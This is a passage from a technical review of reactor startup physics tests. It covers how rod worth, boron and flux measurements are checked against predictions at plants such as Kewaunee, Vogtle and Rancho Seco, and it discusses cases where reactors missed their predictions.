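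### Checking the fuel pattern

Kewaunee also had review criteria for the flux map. At low power, detectors in symmetric positions had to agree within 10%, and the power tilt between quarters of the core had to stay below 4%. These limits tightened to 6% and 2% once the reactor was running steadily at power. The company set no acceptance limit at zero power because the flux pattern is hard to predict without the steadying effect of heat.

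In 1984 the mapping equipment had problems, so the staff skipped the zero-power map and took the first one at about a quarter of full power. Readings from symmetric detectors differed by up to 7.5% on that map and 8.1% on the next, at 44% power. The company lists xenon as steady for the second map, so the 6% limit seems to apply, but it reports that every map met its criteria, possibly because it counted 44% as low power. By 72% power the largest difference was about 1%.

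The national standard has since become stricter on this point. It used to allow a wider tolerance for detectors near the edge of the core, where low-power readings were poor. A user who suspected that the change had little to do with safety sent an inquiry to the American Nuclear Society. The society replied that measurement systems had improved, so a difference above 10% between symmetric positions was now unusual even at the edge and might mean that something was wrong (ANS, 2013).

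### The same checks at Calvert Cliffs and Vogtle

Calvert Cliffs Unit 1 in Maryland restarted on 21 December 1980. With all rods out, its operators measured a critical boron concentration of 1,300 ppm against a prediction of 1,302. With five groups of rods inserted, they measured 1,008 ppm against a prediction of 1,028. The plant allowed a difference of 100 ppm, and both results would also have met Kewaunee's review limit of 50 ppm. At the boron worth implied by the plant's tenth startup, about 8.7 pcm per ppm, the two differences are roughly 17 and 170 pcm.

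An inspector checked the original records the following May. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report No. 50-317/81-14* (1981) confirms both the result with the rods inserted and the temperature coefficient at zero power. The inspector also found a typing error in the plant's summary, which gave a rod position as 105 inches instead of 102, and that an engineer had calculated the critical boron concentration from personal notes rather than the written procedure.

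The inspector listed the measurement with the rods inserted under shutdown margin and noted that it was well within 100 ppm of the prediction. The measured boron fell by 292 ppm when the rods went in, against a predicted 274 ppm, so the rods were about 7% stronger than expected. On its own, the 100 ppm tolerance is a weak check of the rods, because an error of 100 ppm at one end of a 274 ppm change is equivalent to a 36% error in rod worth. The plant therefore needed its separate measurements of the rods, which the inspector also reviewed.

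The tolerance on the temperature coefficient at Calvert Cliffs was wide too. The predicted coefficient was +2.57 pcm/°F and the measured one was +2.41. (The inspector's listed correction would give +2.39, a difference too small to matter.) The tolerance was 3 pcm/°F, more than the predicted value, so any result between −0.43 and +5.57 would have passed. Passing therefore doesn't establish whether the coefficient is positive or negative. The test can catch a large error in the calculation, but the licence limit on the coefficient needs a separate check.

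Vogtle Unit 1, a larger Westinghouse plant in Georgia with 193 assemblies, came closer to its limits in November 1991. Georgia Power's *Vogtle Nuclear Plant Unit Number 1, Cycle 4 Startup Test Report* (1992) gives a critical boron concentration of 2,112 ppm, 54 ppm below the predicted 2,166. That difference is about 440 pcm at Kewaunee's boron worth, and probably somewhat less at Vogtle's, because each ppm has less effect when the water already holds so much boron.

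That result would have failed Kewaunee's review criterion. It passed at Vogtle because the plant used a revised tolerance of +50/−70 ppm, which Westinghouse had recommended for cores designed to run longer and therefore loaded with more boron. The change has some justification, since 50 ppm is 3.8% of Kewaunee's prediction but only 2.3% of Vogtle's. However, Georgia Power does not say when the tolerance was revised. The test was fair if Westinghouse proposed the change before the startup, but it proved very little if someone widened the limit after seeing the −54 ppm result.

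Vogtle's isothermal coefficient was +2.77 pcm/°F against a predicted +2.96. Subtracting the calculated effect of the fuel, −1.78, gives a moderator coefficient of +4.55, below the plant's licence limit of +7.0. If the measured isothermal coefficient had been 2.9 pcm/°F higher than predicted, it would have met a tolerance of 3, but the moderator coefficient would have been +7.64, above the licence limit. At Kewaunee, where the coefficient had to be negative in the operating range, even Vogtle's actual value would have been too high.

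### Measuring a bank by dilution

The dilution method described earlier is the oldest of the three common ways to measure rod worth. Blake's *Investigation of Error Sources During Core Reactivity Measurements* describes the chart it produces. As the boron concentration falls, reactivity climbs in a nearly straight line. Each time the operator inserts the bank a few steps, reactivity drops at once and then climbs again, which gives the trace a sawtooth shape. An engineer draws a line along each climb and measures the vertical gap between neighbouring lines, which is the worth of that short bank movement.

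The reactivity computer produces this trace by turning the usual equations around. Those equations predict how the neutron population n will change for a known reactivity. The computer already has n, from a detector outside the reactor vessel, and solves for the reactivity:

ρ(t) = β + (l/n) dn/dt − (1/n) Σ λᵢβᵢ ∫ n(t′) e^(−λᵢ(t−t′)) dt′

The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier equations. The integral adds up the late neutrons still arriving from fissions at all past times t′. If n has been constant for a long time, the last term equals β and the reactivity is zero. If n is rising, the late neutrons come from when there were fewer fissions, so the last term is smaller than β and the reactivity is positive.

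Because n appears only in ratios, the computer doesn't have to convert detector current into a number of neutrons, but it does need β and the other constants. Before the tests at Kewaunee, operators withdrew rods to add about 25, 50 and 75 pcm and compared the computer's readings with values calculated from the signal's doubling time. If the two differed by more than about 2%, they investigated. This check can detect a faulty computer but not a wrong value for β, because both calculations use the same value.

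The boron measurement gives a partly independent check. When Kewaunee's staff inserted bank C in 1984, the boron concentration fell by 111 ppm, exactly as predicted, but the reactivity computer measured the bank's worth as 4.5% below the prediction. Either the boron and the bank were both weaker than calculated, or the computer was reading low.

At a new four-loop plant, Westinghouse used this kind of comparison to catch a bad measurement. Engineers first measured the reactivity worth of control bank D as 1,222.6 pcm, with a boron change of 130 ppm. For other banks, a high or low measured worth came with a high or low boron change, but bank D did not fit this pattern. When they repeated the measurement, they got 1,361.6 pcm and 131 ppm. The measured worth had risen by 11% while the boron change was almost the same, so they kept the second value. They never established what caused the first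 error.

### Swapping one bank for another

Dilution is slow because operators have to wait for the boron to mix and keep taking samples. Rod exchange, also called rod swap, uses dilution only for the reference bank, the one with the highest predicted worth. Camden, Palowitch and Tuley set out the method for Westinghouse in *Rod Bank Worth Measurements Utilizing Bank Exchange* (1982).

The operators begin with the reference bank almost fully inserted and the core critical. They insert the bank they want to measure, X, while withdrawing the reference bank to compensate. Once X is fully inserted and the core is critical again, they record the reference bank's position. The stronger X is, the farther they have to withdraw the reference bank. They keep the boron concentration constant throughout.

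Westinghouse kept the equations confidential, but they follow from the steps. Imagine withdrawing the reference bank completely, inserting X, and then lowering the reference bank until the core is critical. The reactivity changes must add up to zero, which gives:

W_X = R(h₀→H) − α R(h→H)

W_X is the worth of bank X. R is the measured worth of the reference bank between two heights, h₀ is its starting height, h its final height and H its height when fully withdrawn. The operators measured R with X out of the core, but the last movement takes place with X inserted, which changes the flux around the reference bank. The factor α corrects for this change and comes from the design code, because the effect is inconvenient to measure. For this reason, according to a note in Kewaunee's table of criteria, "measured" means inferred when the plant uses rod exchange.

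Kewaunee's owner and Westinghouse tried the method there in May 1978 and analysed the results separately. Each calculated the correction both from the worth of a single step of the reference bank and from the bank's worth over a longer stretch.

| Bank | Owner's prediction (pcm) | Owner, single step | Owner, longer stretch | Westinghouse, single step | Westinghouse, longer stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
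| Control A | 929 | 972 | 966 | 974 | 976 |
| Control B | 796 | 677 | 694 | 694 | 699 |
| Control C (reference) | 1,043 | 1,025 | 1,025 | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| Control D | 683 | 702 | 678 | 702 | 696 |
| Shutdown A | 660 | 720 | 705 | 712 | 717 |
| Shutdown B | 660 | 716 | 710 | 716 | 722 |
| Total | 4,771 | 4,812 | 4,778 | 4,822 | 4,834 |

The choice of analysis changed individual worths by up to 3.5% and the total worth by 1.2%. The owner's two results for control bank B are 14.9% and 12.8% below the prediction, so the choice nearly put the bank over the 15% review limit.

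At the four-loop plant, Westinghouse measured banks by both dilution and exchange, but the figures are not directly comparable because different banks were inserted in each test. At the end of the exchange test, only the reference bank was inserted with control bank B, and the method calculated B's worth as if it were alone, giving 782.6 pcm. In the dilution test, with two other banks fully inserted, B was worth 1,330.5 pcm. Engineers therefore compared each result with a prediction for the same arrangement. All the results met the review criteria except the dilution result for control bank A. Camden and colleagues describe the agreement with predictions at two-, three- and four-loop plants as excellent, though Westinghouse withheld most of the numbers.

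The 1991 test at Vogtle used the same method, with shutdown bank B as the reference. All nine banks had lower measured worths than predicted. The last column shows what the differences would be if the reference bank had matched its prediction and the other measured worths had risen in proportion.

| Bank | Predicted worth and tolerance (pcm) | Measured worth (pcm) | Difference | Difference after rescaling |
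|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control A | 337 ± 100 | 267.5 | −20.6% | −16.7% |
| Control B | 733 ± 110 | 717.8 | −2.1% | +2.7% |
| Control C | 845 ± 127 | 768.8 | −9.0% | −4.5% |
| Control D | 483 ± 100 | 459.0 | −5.0% | −0.3% |
| Shutdown A | 210 ± 100 | 207.2 | −1.3% | +3.5% |
| Shutdown B (reference) | 940 ± 94 | 896.0 | −4.7% | 0 |
| Shutdown C | 435 ± 100 | 423.9 | −2.6% | +2.2% |
| Shutdown D | 436 ± 100 | 429.5 | −1.5% | +3.3% |
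| Shutdown E | 490 ± 100 | 434.7 | −11.3% | −6.9% |
| Total | 4,909 ± 491 | 4,604.4 | −6.2% | −1.6% |

After rescaling, four banks are stronger than predicted and four weaker, and most of the shortfall in the total is gone. All nine low results depend on one dilution measurement, so they are not independent evidence that the rods were weak. If the reactivity computer read 4.7% low during that measurement, the error lowered every worth in the table. The reference bank may also really have been weak. Either way, the total was within 10% of the prediction and Vogtle passed.

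Control bank A's worth was more than 15% low and would have failed at Kewaunee. It passed at Vogtle because the plant followed the rule that Camden and colleagues proposed, which allows a difference of 15% or 100 pcm, whichever is larger. The fixed allowance makes technical sense because the equation above calculates the worth of a weak bank as a small difference between two large numbers. At the four-loop plant, control bank A was worth 296 pcm, and the term containing α was about 1,065 pcm. A 3% error in α would change the inferred worth by 32 pcm, or 11%. For control bank C, worth 870 pcm, the same error would change the result by less than 2%.

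The disadvantage is that the test is a loose check on the weakest banks. Vogtle's shutdown bank A could have had barely half its predicted worth and still passed.

The method also assumes that the reference bank is the strongest. At Kewaunee in 1984, the predictions for banks C and A were 942 and 940 pcm, but A turned out to be stronger. Withdrawing bank C completely did not make up for inserting A, so the staff had to measure the remainder with the reactivity computer.

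### The dynamic method

In Westinghouse's third method, operators move each bank in and out at full speed without changing the boron concentration, and record the signals from detectors outside the vessel. *Methodology of the Westinghouse dynamic rod worth measurement technique*, a 1992 paper by Westinghouse and Wisconsin Electric Power, describes the first trials, at the two Point Beach reactors in Wisconsin, and reports accuracy comparable to that of dilution and exchange.

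Moving the bank quickly makes the signal harder to interpret. The movement changes the shape of the flux as well as its level, while the delayed neutrons still follow the earlier shape. The detectors outside the vessel mainly register neutrons from the nearest assemblies, so their signal can fall by more or less than the average for the whole core. The inverse equation treats the core as a single point, so it cannot correct for this. According to *Dynamic Rod Worth Measurement*, a later Westinghouse article, the analysis relies on three-dimensional simulations of the rod movement over time. The article reports excellent results from many startups, but the method's developers wrote both it and the 1992 paper.

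### Does using the design code weaken the check?

All three methods use some calculation in the measurement, and even the boron result can depend on a prediction. ANS allows operators to leave the first control bank slightly inserted and use its predicted worth to correct the boron to the value for all rods out. The inserted part may be worth no more than 200 pcm or 20% of the bank's total worth, whichever is smaller. If the predicted worth of a 200 pcm insertion were wrong by 10%, the boron result would change by about 2.5 ppm at Kewaunee's boron worth, far below the 50 ppm tolerance.

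Rod exchange depends more heavily on the code, but a fault in a strong bank is still hard to miss. Suppose control bank C at the four-loop plant had lost 10% of its worth, or 87 pcm. The operators, who read the reference bank's position directly rather than from the code, would have found it about 15 steps from where it would otherwise have been, assuming the usual 228 steps of travel. The inferred worth would look normal only if α were also wrong by about 18% in the right direction. For the much weaker bank A, an error of less than 3% in α could mask a 10% loss, so the test gives poor protection there.

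The other danger is that one mistake might affect both the prediction and the correction. Camden and colleagues tested this by simulating cores that differed from the design. In one case they lowered the enrichment of the fresh fuel by 0.05 percentage points and the burnup of the previous cycle by 2,000 megawatt-days per tonne, changes they considered unrealistically large. They then calculated the results that dilution and exchange would each give. Both sets of results differed from the original predictions in nearly the same way, so using the code's correction did not hide the difference.

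That is good evidence about wrong inputs, such as fuel that differs from the specification, but weaker evidence about errors in the code itself. The same Westinghouse code produced both the predictions and the simulated measurements, so if it handled some piece of physics badly, it would do so in both. The measurements at real plants are better evidence about code errors, and the boron concentration and flux map give further checks that do not involve α.

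The simulations also showed that a good result for the total doesn't guarantee an equally good result for the shutdown margin. When Camden and colleagues changed the fuel in the three-loop core, which had a strong bank near its edge, the total worth of the separately measured banks moved in one direction and the worth of all the rods with the strongest one stuck out of the core moved in the other. The shutdown margin depends on the second quantity, although it changed less than the worths of the individual banks did.

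Wisconsin Public Service Corporation describes a cleaner comparison, in which the code affects only the prediction. The code can predict where the reference bank will stand when bank X is fully inserted and the core is critical, and operators can compare that with the bank's measured position. Engineers convert the position into a worth because the safety analysis uses worths, but keeping the raw position lets anyone repeat the comparison later with a better code. For the dynamic method, the equivalent would be to keep the detector signals and compare them with simulated ones.

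### When the instrument is wrong

A fault in the detector signal can matter more than any of these corrections. Blake saw reactivity traces with the wrong shape at several startups and investigated them. The reactivity kept drifting after operators withdrew a bank and stopped, when it should have stayed constant. Lines that should have been straight in the temperature and rod tests were curved.

He built a computer model of the core, the detector and the reactivity computer, and tried the possible causes one at a time. Drifting boron didn't fit, because the drift would have continued in the same direction before and after the rod movement. Heat from fission didn't fit, because operators had raised the power ten times higher without seeing any sign of it. A miscalibrated reactivity computer could produce similar shapes only if its error exceeded the 4% the plant's check allowed.

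Gamma radiation from the used fuel did fit the observations. It adds a small constant current to the detector signal. The inverse equation works with ratios, so multiplying the signal by a constant doesn't affect the calculated reactivity, but adding a constant does. In a typical rod withdrawal, the signal rises from 19% to 85% of full scale. A background of 2% of full scale would be about a tenth of the signal at the start and a fortieth at the end, so the computer would underestimate the early growth and the calculated reactivity would appear to rise slowly.

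Blake found that a 2% background reproduced one of the withdrawal traces almost exactly, while 1% gave too little curvature and 3% too much. He then simulated the temperature and rod worth measurements with the same 2%, and the simulated curves matched those too. This is fairly convincing, because he had chosen the value before trying it on those two tests. One trace with a downward drift remained unexplained, and he suspected a hardware fault.

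In the simulation, a true temperature coefficient of −7 pcm/°F appeared as about −3, an error bigger than Kewaunee's whole tolerance. Rod movements were off by about 13%, more than the limit on total worth. A plant couldn't remove the error with a fixed correction, because its size depended on how the flux changed during the test and where the engineer drew the lines. A small background current could make a sound core fail its tests or, if it offset a real fault, let a bad one pass. The error shows up as curvature in the traces, so an engineer who records only the final number loses the evidence of it.

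### What the plant does after a miss

At Kewaunee, the response depended on which criterion a result missed. If it missed a review criterion, the test engineer checked the data and the predictions for mistakes, and had to present the findings to the plant's safety review committee before the reactor reached full power. If a low-power test missed an acceptance criterion, the committee had to review the result before power rose above 5%. The plant could not exceed 5% power without verifying its shutdown margin.

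Under the new rule, if the rod exchange results missed their acceptance limit, the staff had to measure the remaining control banks and one of the two shutdown banks by dilution. The 1979 programme had said only that they "may" do so. Dilution is slower but depends less on the design code, so it is a sensible check when the code may have caused the miss.

Westinghouse wanted plants to have more freedom after a missed criterion. Camden and colleagues recommended an evaluation within 60 days of full-power operation if the test missed a review criterion and within 30 days if it missed an acceptance criterion, with no undue restriction on power in the meantime. They argued that rod worth matters most in an accident where a steam pipe breaks. That accident is worst at the end of the cycle, and a month of operation would not bring the core near that condition.

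Kewaunee's figures support part of the argument, since in 1984 the rods could have been 41% too weak at the start of the cycle without using up the margin. But the argument depends on operators knowing what kind of fault they have. Weak rods at the start of a cycle may be harmless for a month, but misplaced fuel, which can also distort rod worths, may overheat as soon as power rises. Camden and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring the other tests, including the limits on the power distribution, to have passed. Kewaunee's rule is safer when nobody has yet explained the result, but it delays the plant.

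Sometimes a mismatch comes from an error in the prediction. During the 1978 trial at Kewaunee, the owner's predictions agreed well with the measured rod worths, and Westinghouse's agreed less well. Westinghouse reviewed its analysis and found an error. The rods were fine, and without the comparison Westinghouse might have carried the mistake into later analyses.

Calvert Cliffs Unit 1 missed a prediction in a different way in July 1988. Baltimore Gas and Electric's *Summary of Startup Testing for Calvert Cliffs Unit One Cycle Ten* (1988) records that at 60% power, the measured power of the centre assembly was outside its 10% review limit. The company concluded that the plant had raised power more slowly than the prediction assumed. A core's recent history affects its power distribution, partly because xenon takes hours to build up. When the designers repeated the calculation with the actual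 history, the centre assembly's measured power was about 4% above the new prediction.

The designers' change to the prediction after seeing the measurement was reasonable because it replaced an assumed power history with the recorded one, which they could have supplied without knowing the power of any assembly. If they had instead adjusted the fuel's enrichment or an absorber's strength until the prediction for the centre assembly matched the measurement, the match would not have been evidence that the prediction was sound. The later comparisons, at 85% and near full power, also met the criteria.

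## Reactors that missed their predictions

A measured value can miss its prediction because the designers gave the code wrong inputs, because the code's model of the core was inadequate, or because the operators misread an instrument. Each cause needs a different remedy, and engineers can't identify the cause from the size of the miss. The table lists five reactors where a startup test produced a result the designers had not expected.

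| Reactor | Stage | Expected | Measured | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTR, Japan | Fuel loading, 1998 | Critical with 16 ± 1 fuel columns | 19 columns | Wrong inputs |
| Superphénix, France | Zero-power tests, 1985 | Rod worths from the design calculation | Roughly 10% weaker | Inadequate model |
| Rancho Seco, California | Zero-power tests, 1974 | Ejected rod worth of 900 pcm | 1,240 pcm | Probably an inadequate model |
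| Fort St. Vrain, Colorado | Rod withdrawal towards criticality | A 1/M curve that sags | A curve that bulges | Misread instrument |
| Ringhals 3, Sweden | 97% power, cycle that began in 2014 | Radial power peaking within its limit | Slightly above the limit | Probably bent fuel, plus other errors |

### Impurities in the graphite at HTTR

Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) uses graphite instead of water to slow its neutrons, and helium to carry away the heat. Its fuel sits in 30 columns of graphite blocks. Before the first startup in November 1998, the operators replaced dummy graphite blocks in the core with fuel, working from the outer ring inwards. After each step they withdrew all the control rods and used the 1/M extrapolation described earlier to judge how close the core was to critical.

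The designers had predicted that the core would go critical with 16 columns, give or take one, but it needed 19. With all 30 columns in place, it had about 12,000 pcm more reactivity than it needed to be critical, according to Bays. The last 11 columns therefore added about 1,100 pcm each on average, so a miss of three columns is very roughly 3,000 pcm, at least ten times the usual error in a PWR's boron prediction. The miss was in the safe direction during loading, because the core went critical later than expected. The operators were also not relying on the prediction, since they could use the 1/M curve to see criticality approaching whether or not the designers were right.

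The designers had made the prediction with a Monte Carlo code and again with a chain of simpler codes, and both gave 16 ± 1. This agreement does not rule out a mistake in the description of the graphite, because two calculations that start from the same description will share any mistake in it.

The designers based their prediction on the wrong figures for nitrogen in the fuel blocks and boron in the dummy blocks. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so one part per million of boron raises the absorption of pure graphite by about a fifth. Nitrogen absorbs them much less readily than boron, but still several hundred times as readily as carbon.

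The designers then revised the two impurity levels, the nuclear data and the way their codes treated the fuel, which consists of coated grains less than a millimetre across. The new prediction was 18 ± 1 columns. Because they changed several things, it isn't clear how much of the two-column shift came from the impurities. The treatment of the fuel grains is part of the model, not an input. Bays mentions two further explanations that also concern the model: neutrons may have streamed along the empty control rod holes, and the codes spread the burnable absorbers evenly through the blocks. HTTR is therefore mostly, but not purely, a case of wrong inputs.

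Japanese researchers had tested their codes on a low-power stack of fuel and graphite built for the purpose. Their predictions for the reactor were still wrong, because a code that works for one stack of graphite needs the right impurity figures for another.

If boron in the dummy blocks was an important cause, the error should have shrunk as fuel replaced those blocks. The results fit this, since the computed excess reactivity of the full core was 12,400 pcm, only 3.3% above the measured value. But Bays's comparison of HTTR's computed and measured values uses the revised calculation of 18 ± 1 columns, not the original 16, against the measured 19. Some of the other computed values may also have been calculated after the measurements, which would make them explanations rather than predictions.

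### Rods weaker than designed at Superphénix

Superphénix ran on fast neutrons, was cooled by liquid sodium, and first went critical in September 1985. It was essentially a scaled-up version of an earlier French reactor, Phénix, with more than five times the power. Its 21 main control rods contained boron carbide as the absorber and were arranged in two rings, with six in the inner and 15 in the outer.

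In a core this large, moving one rod can distort the flux far away, so staff measured the rods in many combinations. They withdrew one ring and left the other fully inserted. They also started with every rod inserted and withdrew neighbouring ones in turn until the core went critical. In another test they left a single rod out to represent a fuel assembly loaded by mistake in a rod's place.

Bays reports that the design calculations overestimated the rod worths by around 10%. Kewaunee's owner allowed for a shortfall of about that size when it calculated the shutdown margin, and with that allowance had only 62 pcm to spare. The French programme set up a task force to deal with the problem, although specialists already knew that codes for fast reactors tended to overestimate rod worths.

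One cause was how the codes represented a control rod. *Control Rod Heterogeneity Effects in Liquid-Metal Fast Breeder Reactors* (Carta, Granget and colleagues, 1988) explains that in a large reactor of this type, a rod's worth depends strongly on how the absorber pins are arranged inside it. A simple model spreads the absorber atoms evenly through the whole rod. In a real rod, the atoms on the outside of a pin absorb some of the neutrons before they reach the inside. The inner atoms therefore absorb fewer neutrons than the model assumes, so the model overestimates the rod's worth.

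The designers corrected this by giving the uniform rod in their model new cross sections that accounted for the real rod's structure. They also adjusted the nuclear data to reduce the remaining differences. In *Measurement and Predictions of Control Rod Worth*, Gauthier, Cabrillat and colleagues (1990) report that a new calculation method agreed better with the measurements. Bays says more bluntly that the team, in effect, calibrated the calculated values to the measured ones.

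Both descriptions can be true. A rod's structure is known before startup, so modeling it better could have improved the original prediction. The nuclear data, however, were adjusted to fit the measurements.

The power distribution gave a partly separate check. Staff placed small metal foils in and around the core and measured how strongly the neutrons had activated them. The errors in the rod worths had also distorted the calculated flux, and Cabrillat and Martini (1990) found that the calculated profiles fitted best when the calculation reproduced the rods' reactivity well. Correcting the rod worths therefore improved the flux results too, which is some evidence that the correction fixed a real error. This evidence is limited because the designers also used correction factors derived from the experiments to match the flux.

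The same error affected the temperature and power coefficients. The staff measured those against the worth of a control rod, which the design codes had not predicted well. Bays says the coefficients agreed reasonably with the predictions, but the calculated values had an uncertainty of 20–30%. A comparison with that much uncertainty would not meet ISO's condition that an accurate prediction must exist.

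### A rod that was too strong at Rancho Seco

Rancho Seco, a PWR near Sacramento, California, had a rod worth that was too high, whereas those at Superphénix were too low. The reactor first went critical on 16 September 1974. Five days later, during the zero-power tests, staff measured the reactivity that a single ejected rod would add. The NRC's *Nonroutine Rept 1* records the result as 1.24%, or 1,240 pcm, with the control rods near the deepest position the plant's rules allowed at zero power.

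The NRC's *Supplement No. 2 to the Safety Evaluation* (1978) gives the prediction as 900 pcm and the limit as 1,000 pcm. The rod was 38% stronger than predicted and 24% over the limit. The limit did not apply during low-power physics tests, so the measurement broke no rule, but the plant could not have operated normally with its rods in that position.

The severity of an ejection accident depends mainly on how far the reactivity exceeds the threshold of roughly 650 pcm set by the delayed neutrons. An ejection would have exceeded that threshold by about 250 pcm according to the prediction, and by about 590 pcm according to the measurement. In the simplest model of the resulting power burst, the energy released before the hot fuel stops it is proportional to this excess, so the accident would have released more than twice the expected energy.

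The worth of an ejected rod depends on where the other rods are. If many rods are deep in the core, they suppress the flux around them, and removing one opens a region where neutrons multiply freely. The vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, had used a relationship between the worth of the inserted rods and the worth of a rod that might be ejected. After the test, it did more calculations and derived a new relationship from all the available calculations and measurements.

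The plant then used the new relationship to set a stricter limit on how far operators could insert the rods at zero power, and the NRC approved the change. With the rods kept higher, the ejected rod worth met its criterion. The plant also required operators to position the control rods before diluting the boron, because otherwise they could bring the core to critical with the rods too deep. The NRC later added this rule to the licence conditions.

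The NRC does not name a physical cause. The decision to replace the relationship suggests that the vendor's model was at fault, because a mistake in the description of this one core would have required a corrected input instead. Babcock & Wilcox's *Report of Ejected Rod Worth Testing in Excess of 1.0% dk/k* (1974) covers the first two reactors at Oconee in South Carolina as well as Rancho Seco. In the covering letter, the company told the regulator that none of its plants had ever operated unsafely.

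Oconee 1 was the prototype, with a core substantially the same as Rancho Seco's. It had gone through a long programme of startup tests the year before and, according to the NRC, met every acceptance criterion. The prediction for Rancho Seco was still off by 38%. When the NRC reviewed the vendor's methods a few years later, it found that they tended to overestimate the worth of ejected rods, by up to 170 pcm. The 1974 prediction erred in the dangerous direction, underestimating the worth by twice that amount.

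Other results from the same tests showed no sign of a problem. When staff dropped the rods together, the reactivity they removed was within 1% of the prediction. To measure the worth of the strongest rod with all the others inserted, staff dropped the rods once with it and once without it, then took the difference. The result was 3,490 pcm, 11% below the predicted 3,910. They used the higher predicted value to calculate the shutdown margin, because a stronger stuck rod leaves a smaller margin. The total can therefore be almost exactly right even when one rod is weaker than predicted in one arrangement and another is much stronger than predicted in a different one.

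The measurements later stopped a test at another plant. The owner of Davis-Besse 1 in Ohio wanted to measure the reactor's strongest rod by a method that would make the reactor critical with all the regulating rods inserted. Seyfrit (1977), in *Stuck Rod Measurement for Davis Besse Unit No. 1*, used the curve from Rancho Seco to estimate that an ejected rod would then be worth 1,900 pcm. According to the plant's safety analysis, ejecting a rod worth more than about 1,500 pcm could rupture the reactor vessel. Seyfrit acknowledged that the analysis might be too pessimistic, but said it was the only one available. He recommended rejecting the test and using Rancho Seco's method of two rod drops, which is less accurate but leaves fewer rods in the core when the reactor is critical.

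By then the vendor's newer plants were starting up without such surprises. Florida Power Corporation's *Startup Report* (1977) describes favourable agreement between the zero-power measurements and the predictions at Crystal River 3, the seventh plant in the series.

### Misleading signals at Fort St. Vrain

The trouble at Fort St. Vrain, another helium-cooled graphite reactor, came from the detectors. The design calculations were fairly good. Bays lists a measured shutdown margin of 9,600 pcm against a computed 9,800, and temperature coefficients within 4% of the computed values.

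During fuel loading in December 1973 and January 1974, staff used temporary detectors inside the core, and the 1/M curve sagged as it should. With the core full, they plotted 1/M again while withdrawing control rods, this time using the six permanent detectors in wells in the concrete vessel around the core. The curve bulged, which made criticality look further away than it was.

The permanent detectors picked up mostly neutrons from the outer part of the core. When the inner and outer control rods were at different depths, the flux changed shape, and the signal no longer rose in step with the average for the whole core.

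In an invented example, withdrawing some rods raises k from 0.90 to 0.95. The core now multiplies the source neutrons by 20 instead of 10, so 1/M falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and one more step of the same size will make the core critical. But if the rods came from the centre, the detectors at the edge might register only 70% of the proper level, or 14 instead of 20. The operators would then calculate 1/M as 0.071, a drop of only 0.029, and at that rate they would expect criticality in two and a half steps instead of one.

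The remedy was a procedure that limited how fast operators could withdraw the rods. This gave them more time to notice if the core was closer to critical than they thought, though it didn't make the detectors more accurate.

Blake investigated another instrument problem at PWRs, where gamma background added an unwanted current to the signal. At Fort St. Vrain, the signal came from real neutrons, and the mistake was to treat them as representative of the whole core. Testing the detectors' electronics would not have found that mistake.

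Temperature measurements at Fort St. Vrain caused similar confusion. Staff calculated the power of each fuel region from the helium's flow and temperature rise. Regions on the north boundary seemed to produce less power than predicted and regions on the south boundary more, which suggested a power tilt. After an investigation, the engineers attributed the discrepancy to the position of the thermometers and to cool helium in the north boundary region, so the core's actual power distribution may have been close to the prediction.

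### A prediction that held for a new fuel

A reactor can be unusual and still match its predictions. The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, used uranium dissolved in hot liquid salt instead of solid fuel. Pumps circulated the salt through a graphite core. The reactor ran on uranium-235 from 1965 until March 1968. The laboratory then replaced that uranium with uranium-233, an isotope that nobody had used before in a reactor able to produce substantial power.

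*Zero-Power Experiments with 233U in the MSRE* (Engel and Prince, 1972) describes the tests that followed in October and November 1968. The reactor went critical with 1.9% less uranium than calculated, with an uncertainty of 1%. The rod worths, the temperature coefficient and the effect of adding uranium were within 7% of the predicted values. The table gives Bays's figures for both fuels, converted to pcm.

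| Quantity | Uranium-235, measured | Uranium-235, calculated | Uranium-233, measured | Uranium-233, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium needed for criticality (grams per litre) | 32.85 ± 0.30 | 33.06 | 15.15 ± 0.1 | 15.30 |
| Worth of rod 1 (pcm) | 2,260 ± 60 | 2,110 | 2,580 ± 70 | 2,750 |
| Worth of all three rods (pcm) | 5,590 ± 160 | 5,460 | 6,900 ± 200 | 7,010 |
| Isothermal temperature coefficient (pcm/°F) | −7.3 ± 2 | −8.1 | −8.5 ± 2 | −8.8 |
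| Reactivity lost when the fuel circulates (pcm) | 212 ± 4 | 222 | Not measured | 93 |

The error for uranium-233 calculated from these uranium concentrations is 1%, smaller than the 1.9% that Engel and Prince give. Both are much smaller than HTTR's error of three columns in 19.

The laboratory had two advantages over HTTR's designers. It had started the same core three years earlier, so the graphite and the rods were familiar. It also measured the most uncertain input, the old uranium still in the system. About 17 litres of used salt remained in a drain tank after the cleaning. Staff added 0.9 kg of uranium-238, measured how much the mix of isotopes changed, and calculated from this how much uranium had been there before. They did this before loading the new fuel, so they could not have chosen the figure to fit the result.

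The 1/M method normally starts from a count of neutrons with no fuel in the core, but the new fuel gave off so many neutrons of its own that this count was useless as a baseline. Staff used the first filling with uranium as the baseline instead, so they had to add fuel twice before they could extrapolate. They stopped within half a kilogram of the expected critical point and added the rest in capsules of about 95 grams.

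The predicted temperature coefficient matched the measured one to within 4%, but the measurement was uncertain by almost a quarter, so it could not have revealed a modest error. For rod 1, the prediction and measurement differed by 170 pcm, more than twice the measurement uncertainty, which suggests an error in the calculation. Bays found no acceptance criteria in the published reports, so the 7% describes how close the predictions came, not a tolerance set in advance.

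The error for rod 1 also changed direction. The calculated worth was 6.6% too low with uranium-235 and 6.6% too high with uranium-233. If the designers had scaled up the second prediction to correct for the first error, they would have predicted about 2,950 pcm and missed by 14%, about twice their actual error.

When the fuel circulates, it carries some of the fragments that emit late neutrons out of the core, which reduces reactivity. The laboratory had measured this loss for uranium-235, but it could not test its prediction for uranium-233 in 1968 because gas bubbles in the salt made the neutron signal too noisy. Engel and Prince also could not use the small error in the critical loading to improve the nuclear data for uranium-233, because they did not know the exact condition of the used reactor well enough and the calculation depended strongly on how it treated neutrons leaking from the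 core.

### Too much power in the centre at Ringhals 3

The main surprises at the other four reactors in the first table came at little or no power, but Ringhals 3 had almost completed its startup when it missed a prediction. Ringhals 3 is a Westinghouse PWR in south-west Sweden with 157 fuel assemblies, and its 32nd cycle began in 2014. Simulations had predicted that every safety-related value would stay within its limits up to full power. At 97% power, a flux map put the radial peaking factor slightly over its limit. This factor compares the heat that the water picks up in the hottest channel with the core average.

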